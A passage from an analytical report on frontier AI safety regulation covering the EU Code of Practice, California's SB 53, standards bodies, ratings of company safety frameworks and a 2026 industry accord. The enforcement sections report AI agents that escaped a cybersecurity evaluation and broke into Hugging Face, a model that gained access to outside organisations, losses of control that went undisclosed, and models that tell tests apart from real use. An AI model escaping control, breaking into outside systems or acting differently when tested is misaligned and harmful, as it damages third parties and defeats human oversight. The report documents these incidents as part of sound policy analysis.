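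The drafters also made the rule on security against theft less specific. The third draft set a minimum of level 3 on RAND's security scale, as in SaferAI's worked example. The final text instead describes the kinds of attacker companies must guard against, such as criminals and disloyal staff. Companies can comply in more ways, but outsiders will find compliance harder to check.

The rule on outside testing stayed in the Code, with exceptions. A company should have qualified independent evaluators test its model unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while there are few such evaluators. A company must publish summaries of its safety framework and test reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but the AI Office receives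 the full documents.

Some companies still thought the Code went too far. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. That month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act for two years. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that some companies objected more to the copyright and transparency rules than to those on catastrophic risk.

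Other critics thought companies had too much influence. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model providers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's reliance on codes and standards leaves providers wide discretion, which could weaken the limits on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). They also think the Act wrongly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. They find that the Act pays little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. Oueslati is affiliated with the Oxford initiative, so some of the sharper criticism comes from inside the network.

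### California's SB 53

California took longer to enact a law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047. According to Lawfare, the bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of researchers for advice.

The working group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and others could check. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow this approach. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group. Newsom signed the bill in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

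The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including:

- how the developer uses national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- how it sets thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe
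- which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights
- how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the severity of the harm but no limit on its probability, so each developer decides how unlikely such an incident has to be.

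SB 53 also makes the work on standards slightly more important. A developer has to describe how it incorporates standards, but the law does not name one or require a minimum. A company could cite the NIST framework and use CLTC's profile to apply it. This would come close to the route from research to law that Schuett and colleagues sketched in 2023.

The law leaves more to the company than the Code does, although it gives the public more to read.

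| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law | Binding on large developers |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers for four compulsory risks | The company describes how it sets its own |
| Duty to stop | The company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No separate duty, but the company has to follow its own framework |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; summaries published where necessary | Published, with redactions allowed |
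| Outside assessment | Required, with exceptions | The company describes how it uses it |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Under the final law, developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, instead of publishing them. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by technology companies.

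The research groups' role in SB 53 is hard to see. The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and Anthropic supported it. The people who wrote the California report came mainly from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, had also been vice-chairs for the EU Code. But a simpler explanation for SB 53 is that legislators made compulsory what companies had already promised in Seoul. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes the law as an attempt to make voluntary commitments enforceable by the state.

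### Advice on putting SB 53 into practice

The groups became more visible once California had to apply the law. Scott Singer of Carnegie and 12 co-authors published *Trust but Verify* (2026) on 10 November, about a year after Newsom signed the bill. The co-authors include Nada Madkour of Berkeley, two people from GovAI, and Ziosi, who began the work at Oxford and later moved to the Ada Lovelace Institute in London.

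Singer and colleagues defend California's SB 53 as a way for legislators to learn. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, people may already have suffered serious harm. Making companies publish their methods and report incidents should give legislators better evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues also think early decisions about the details will shape how California manages risk for years. These details include which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials identify urgent incident reports.

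Singer and colleagues also identify three gaps. California needs more people and organisations who can evaluate models, a way to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. The first gap is serious because a policy with "verify" in its name depends on people who can do the verifying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more optimistic about the law, but their recommendations suggest that the state has so far relied much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do.

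The report may have more influence than its date suggests. Co-author Michael Chen finished his part at Oxford and now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A repeat offender can face a fine of $3 million. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

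Illinois has since passed its own law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, another Washington think tank, these laws and bills from Michigan and Massachusetts show an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Most of the research groups asked for more than publication. A company with a weak framework can still comply with the law if the framework covers the required subjects and the company follows it.

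### The slower route through standards

The EU originally meant the Code to be temporary. Under the AI Act, providers can rely on it until the European standards bodies produce a formal standard for general-purpose models. Once the Commission approves such a standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the Act.

Two committees do most of the relevant standards work. One belongs to the international bodies ISO and IEC, and the other, JTC 21, belongs to their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies send experts, who negotiate the text until they broadly agree. Campos has been one of the experts in both systems. James Gealy leads SaferAI's standards work, and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab has taken part in JTC 21. A small nonprofit can have real influence in such a committee if it brings usable text, because drafting is slow, unpaid work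 for many members. But the committees don't usually publish their working drafts or say who wrote a clause, so outsiders can rarely confirm such influence.

JTC 21 has been drafting standards on risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and other subjects. The risk management draft focuses on harm to people's health, safety and rights, as the research groups want. However, the drafts are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps select job applicants, and not for frontier models as such. The work is also late, which is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

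The existing international standards don't adequately cover frontier AI. ISO/IEC published guidance on AI risk management and a standard for AI management systems in 2023, but both were written mostly for narrower systems. ISO reviews its standards every five years, during which a developer may release several generations of models.

In October 2025 the Oxford initiative published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared in detail the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and several related standards, including the one for medical devices. Its 23 authors included people from SaferAI, CeSIA, the AI Standards Lab and the Standards Council of Canada.

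A comparison of the companies' frameworks with general standards found that each covered things the other lacked. The frameworks name particular dangers, set capability thresholds, and specify when to run tests. Some also provide for reporting serious incidents and for having outsiders stress-test a model. The general standards contain little or nothing about these two practices, though both are important for a technology that changes after its release.

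The frameworks were weaker on the reasoning behind these measures. They often did not define risk or justify their thresholds. They also did not show how a test result translates into a likelihood and severity of harm. Most frameworks were unclear about whether the people responsible for safety would have enough staff and money, which the standards treat as basic.

For future standards, the memo recommends that companies justify their thresholds and tie them to severity and likelihood. It also recommends that they decide in advance what an evaluation can lead to: going ahead, adding safeguards, withholding the model or stopping development. After adding safeguards, they should assess the remaining risk and explain whether they weighed it against the model's benefits.

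The comparison covers what companies wrote, not how they behaved. The memo's recommendations resemble the Code of Practice in many places, but they are not independent support for the Code because Ziosi helped write both. The resemblance does make the memo more useful as a draft for the standard that will one day replace the Code, since committee members can see from it how to express the same duties in terms they already use.

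### The first tests of enforcement

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The first major test had already come in July, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. OpenAI had signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

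The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases. By mid-October the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the office had judged the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient.

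Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to providers that put a model on the EU market, and a model that escapes during a test may never have been on that market. Companies that sign the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If the Act covers only models on the market, the EU's rules miss some of the dangers that the research groups worry about most, because a model can evade control before its developer decides whether to release it.

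California ran into a similar problem. State officials concluded that the attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers, did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the stronger one.

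California also acted through the courts. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but disclosed only 27 of the incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that the company ignored its own safety policies, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incidents openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem.

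The accusation about safety policies is close to what SB 53 was meant to prevent, but the older law's penalty per violation is much smaller. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count the violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta has also asked for an order to end the alleged practices, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

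## Have AI developers adopted the recommended practices?

California accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own safety policies. But a company that fully follows its policies can still run a large risk if they are weak, so GovAI and SaferAI have developed ways to grade what developers promise. By SaferAI's measure, most developers have adopted the outline of a safety framework and a few of the recommended ways of dividing responsibility, but very little of the advice on deciding how much risk is acceptable.

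Most leading developers have at least published a safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, reports that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an industry assessment for SaferAI, found that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had promised frameworks but had not yet published them.

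### GovAI's rubric

In September 2024, only four companies had a safety framework. That month, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by GovAI researchers Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), proposed seven criteria for evaluating these frameworks, each graded from A to F.

| Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|
| Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would the risks stay acceptable? |
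| Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty? |
| Feasibility | How hard is it to meet the commitments? |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to meet them? |
| Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

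Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. Under credibility, for example, a grader looks for a clear causal path from the company's thresholds, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes.

Under the rubric, a common practice is not necessarily a good one. Alaga and colleagues at GovAI point out that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until it has been formally verified as safe, in which case every existing framework could deserve a poor grade for credibility. But a framework with that rule would probably get a poor grade for feasibility, because the rule would be so hard to follow. The rubric does not weight its seven criteria, so two graders could give identical grades and still disagree about which of two frameworks is better. Alaga and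 colleagues list this as a limitation, and also expect graders to have trouble telling neighbouring grades apart.

Outside researchers could assign the grades through a survey or a Delphi study, as could an auditor with access to confidential documents and staff. Only the auditor would have much evidence on compliance and empowerment, which depend on what happens inside the company. GovAI illustrated the rubric with grades for five unnamed sample frameworks but did not grade real companies.

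### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI was more willing to name companies. Its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a developer had published, including research papers and the model cards that accompany new models. For its larger December 2025 assessment, later revised, it looked only at safety frameworks. Counting all publications could have raised the scores of big companies, which publish more than small ones. A research paper may also describe an experiment the company never repeated, whereas a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something.

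The team scored 12 companies on 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each of these four parts counts for a quarter of the total score, and within each part the team gave more weight to the criteria it thought most important.

A company gets 0% on a criterion that it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% in between. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that a company "may consider" something. On the internal audit criterion, Microsoft got 50% because its independent internal audit covers the framework, though it is unclear whether the auditors look at AI risks or only at whether staff follow procedure. G42 got 25% because its internal audits check compliance with the policy rather than whether the safeguards work. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and four others got 0%.

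The overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The other seven ranged from 18% down to Cohere's 8%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Best company | All the best commitments combined |
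|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The 54% is good evidence against the claim that stronger commitments are impossible, since at least one company has already made each of them. It probably overstates what is available, though. Scoring involves judgement, and taking the highest of 12 scores on every criterion tends to select scores that were too generous. A quarter of the best scores (16 of 65) also came from outside the five companies that SaferAI regards as leading in capability. A company with weaker models can more easily promise to stop if they reach a dangerous ability, because it is less likely to have to keep the promise soon.

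### What the frameworks lack

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, mainly because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI gives a figure for severity, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI's figure is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of them states what probability of such an event it would accept, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a one-in-100 chance of killing thousands of people, or insist on one in a million.

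The thresholds for safeguards are just as hard to check. SaferAI looked for statements such as "users get past the model's restrictions in less than 1% of attempts", and no company scored above 10%. Companies did somewhat better on thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's threshold for a model that speeds up AI research, for example, is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But eight companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds like this.

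Campos's complaint about unknown dangers still holds. The test version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, planned a team to identify new categories of risk, but the company later dropped this commitment. In SaferAI's assessment, nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the others scored at most 10%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, since companies mostly describe research they plan to do.

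Adoption of governance recommendations is more mixed. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, two years after GovAI recommended it to them. Only Anthropic has an executive clearly responsible for its framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it is unclear whether this person makes the risky decisions or challenges them. The three lines of defence are mainly meant to separate those two roles. G42 has a risk committee of senior managers. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver each give the board or one of its committees power over safety decisions. The parts of the structure that Schuett recommended in 2022 are therefore spread across different companies.

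Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But the chief executive or other senior managers usually make the final decision, and OpenAI's framework lets its leadership accept whatever risk remains. No company has promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The gap between 20% and 75% on governance suggests that companies could do much better by copying one another. In risk analysis, even the companies' best practices combined reached only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have yet to adopt governance practices that banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago, while risk analysis may need methods that do not exist yet. This is plausible, but it doesn't excuse companies for failing to set risk tolerances, because a company can say how likely a disaster it would accept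 before it knows how to measure the likelihood.

### Promises that became weaker

xAI was one of two companies that changed their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, published in August 2025, it says only that it "may" give qualified red teams fuller copies of its publications. The final version also omits the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

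The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from September 2025, is less specific than the second in several places. The second version gave twice the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous speed-up, while the third refers to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The second named three internal councils that might review the company's decisions, while the third refers to an "appropriate governance function". The third version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. However, DeepMind is the only one of the 12 companies to cover all four areas SaferAI suggests, including harmful manipulation.

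Anthropic made the most important change. In February 2026, it published a third version of its policy without the 2023 promise to pause unilaterally, which had made the original distinctive. SaferAI's assessment, which used the May 2025 version, had given Anthropic and three other companies the highest score, 50%, for a policy of halting when safeguards fall short. Anthropic explained its reasons for the change at length, which lets outsiders argue with the decision. xAI and DeepMind had not done this for their changes.

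The earlier version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI has a similar clause, and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. Under such clauses, if one developer relaxes its safeguards, the others can point to its model and relax theirs, and the first then has no reason to restore its own. The Frontier Model Forum counters that a company with fixed thresholds may lose business to less careful rivals. Both could be true, in which case only an agreement or a law that binds all the developers would solve the problem.

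Some changes may make a framework more accurate. For example, a company should stop using a test if it learns that the test measures the wrong thing. A company may also remove a safeguard's description from its framework but keep using the safeguard. Unless a company publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't distinguish these cases from one where it lowered its standards because it was about to fail them. In xAI's case, the order of events at least gives grounds for suspicion.

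### Can the scores be trusted?

SaferAI's criteria come from the framework that Campos, Papadatos and others at SaferAI published in February 2025. Both men also co-wrote the assessment. A score of 18% therefore means a company's commitments are far from what SaferAI recommends, but the company is not necessarily dangerous. A developer that kept its models weak and safe but never mentioned key risk indicators would score badly.

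Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately chose demanding, aspirational criteria. Regulators and investors may expect a safety framework to provide the same kind of assurance as risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues also say that many of the practices had broad support in GovAI's 2023 survey of experts, but many of those experts belonged to the same network, so their support is not very independent. A better defence is that the team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations, in more than 100,000 words, so a reader who thinks a criterion is unfair can leave it out and recalculate.

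The assessment is based on companies' documents rather than their conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, yet it keeps its marks for the promise. A careful company with a short framework would lose marks for practices that it follows but leaves out of the framework. SaferAI replies that its criteria concern things a company ought to make public, so a low score still means that the published commitments are inadequate. This is fair if the purpose is to hold companies to account. But the scores do not support conclusions about which company is safest, and Stelling and colleagues mostly avoid drawing any.

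Raters that consider more than frameworks rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores developers on their safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Meta's framework has firmer wording and explains its risk scenarios in more detail, but DeepMind publishes more safety research.

Another problem is that SaferAI gives credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A company can score well for thresholds so high that nothing would cross them, or for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI. GovAI's rubric would in principle avoid this, because graders have to judge whether the framework would keep risks acceptable. But that judgement is so difficult that two experts might give the same framework a B and an E. SaferAI's criteria are easier to apply, which makes its scores more consistent.

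SaferAI's clearest conflict of interest is its work for G42. It helped write G42's framework, and G42 then came third overall and second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, but they don't mention any special check on G42's marks when they describe the scoring. The 2026 workshop advised that whoever helps build a risk model should not later audit it, and that advice applies here too.

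The conflict has little effect on the main result, since the median is still 18% without G42. The 54% depends more on G42, which scored highest on several criteria, including external audit and its committee of managers.

### Who took advice from whom

G42 is the clearest case of influence on a company, because people from SaferAI helped write its framework. The framework sets up a frontier AI board that includes the company's head of technology risk and its general counsel. It also provides for yearly external audits, anonymous reporting by staff, and reports at least every six months on tests of dangerous abilities. The research groups had asked for all of these measures.

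However, G42 scored 38% on governance, almost twice the median, and only 18% on risk analysis, one point above the median. Risk analysis includes SaferAI's most distinctive ideas, the numerical tolerance and the paired indicators, and G42 adopted much less of this part even with SaferAI's help. G42 may have thought the numbers premature, or may not have wanted outsiders to hold it to them. G42 also does not compete with OpenAI or Google at the frontier, so its example is a limited guide to what they would accept.

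In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a joint framework in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks, and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may deploy a green model normally, has to strengthen the safeguards on a yellow one, and should suspend work on a red one. The laboratory has also used the framework to test models it did not build, which few other publishers of frameworks have done. Its 2026 technical report covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The zones are similar to risk tiers, an idea that may have come through Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who is affiliated with GovAI, but they could equally have come from ordinary risk matrices.

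Some changes at the largest developers have more obvious causes, such as legal requirements. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53, a few weeks before the law took effect. SaferAI graded Anthropic's older policy because it was more comprehensive, which suggests that the law had not yet led Anthropic to commit to more than it had already promised.

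In November 2026, OpenAI described a new system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable. It also reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, as Campos and colleagues wanted for models that could clearly cause serious harm. The review before internal use fits the research groups' warning that a model can be dangerous before anybody sells it. But OpenAI had a more pressing reason to act than a paper from 2025, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. The timing suggests that this incident prompted the changes, though the research may have influenced which changes the company made.

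Thresholds also seem to affect decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is how CLTC wanted companies to treat uncertain results. But Anthropic's 2023 policy had already tied stronger safeguards to warning signs, so the companies' own frameworks and the evaluators who advised them probably influenced these decisions more than CLTC did.

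Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how effective the frameworks are. Companies and evaluators have little evidence about whether following a framework reduces harm, and testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A capability threshold does not help if a model doesn't show the capability when tested. Most of the frameworks' commitments are also still voluntary.

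This verdict is not fully independent of the research groups. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of the report's chapters, Jessica Newman and Scott Singer were among the writers, and GovAI and SaferAI reviewed a draft. But more than 100 experts contributed, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed the draft. This mixed group's verdict of "uncertain" is more cautious than SaferAI's low scores, and more people would probably accept it.

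### An accord and a plan for self-regulation

On 29 September 2026, American developers agreed to adopt some of the governance practices that SaferAI had found missing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each company will set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether they work, and create a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

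This is close to the three lines of defence that GovAI recommended. It would be a real change, because three of the six companies had scored zero on internal audit in SaferAI's assessment and none had scored above 25%. Only OpenAI had a well-defined board committee for safety.

The resemblance doesn't prove that GovAI influenced the accord. Public companies have auditors and audit committees for their accounts, so a White House official could have proposed the same structure without drawing on AI research. The accord also leaves out ideas more specific to the research groups, such as a stated risk tolerance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the outcome as a continuation of self-regulation.

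In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, as eNCA reports in *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

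Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body for frontier AI at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

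The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a provisional name) would set standards for external testing before release and for incident reporting, and would certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. Strict requirements could remove much of the vague wording for which SaferAI marked the companies down.

李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that, as of late September, the working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for the job. The group also had not decided who would have to join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

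The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an early advocate of responsible scaling policies. Both were closely involved in the thinking behind Anthropic's first framework. The list of possible leaders also included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, but the companies had not yet approached everyone on it. Reports of the list mention nobody from GovAI, SaferAI or CLTC, so the people who developed capability thresholds seem better placed than critics of those thresholds to shape the new standards.

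The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The planned body would have no such supervisor, and its enforcement powers are undefined. A developer that disliked its standards might be able to leave.

An industry body could keep a list of approved auditors and pay them from a common fund, much as researchers had suggested, so an auditor who annoyed one company would not lose its income. But the companies together would still control who gets certified. An auditor would have reason to fear losing its certification if its findings would slow down all of them, for instance by showing that no company's safeguards work against loss of control.

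Smaller developers fear that large ones will use safety standards to limit competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere had the lowest score in SaferAI's assessment, so it might have the most to lose from strict standards, but the concern is reasonable because large companies can afford months of testing more easily than small ones. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, argued that the industry cannot be trusted with voluntary standards and that the world needs binding international rules.

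Even a competent and honest tester needs some way to get problems fixed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She said somebody has to set standards for the measurements, tell the right people when a model fails, and require the company to fix it. Bogen cited finance and aviation, two of the industries that the research groups hold up as models, as industries where outside assessment has repeatedly fallen short.

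A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed giving such evaluators nearly the same access as employees. With that access, they could check compliance and empowerment, the two criteria in GovAI's rubric that nobody can grade from a published document.

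The accord was moving faster than the new body. The six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set dates the following January for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors are due to start before the standards they will check are settled.
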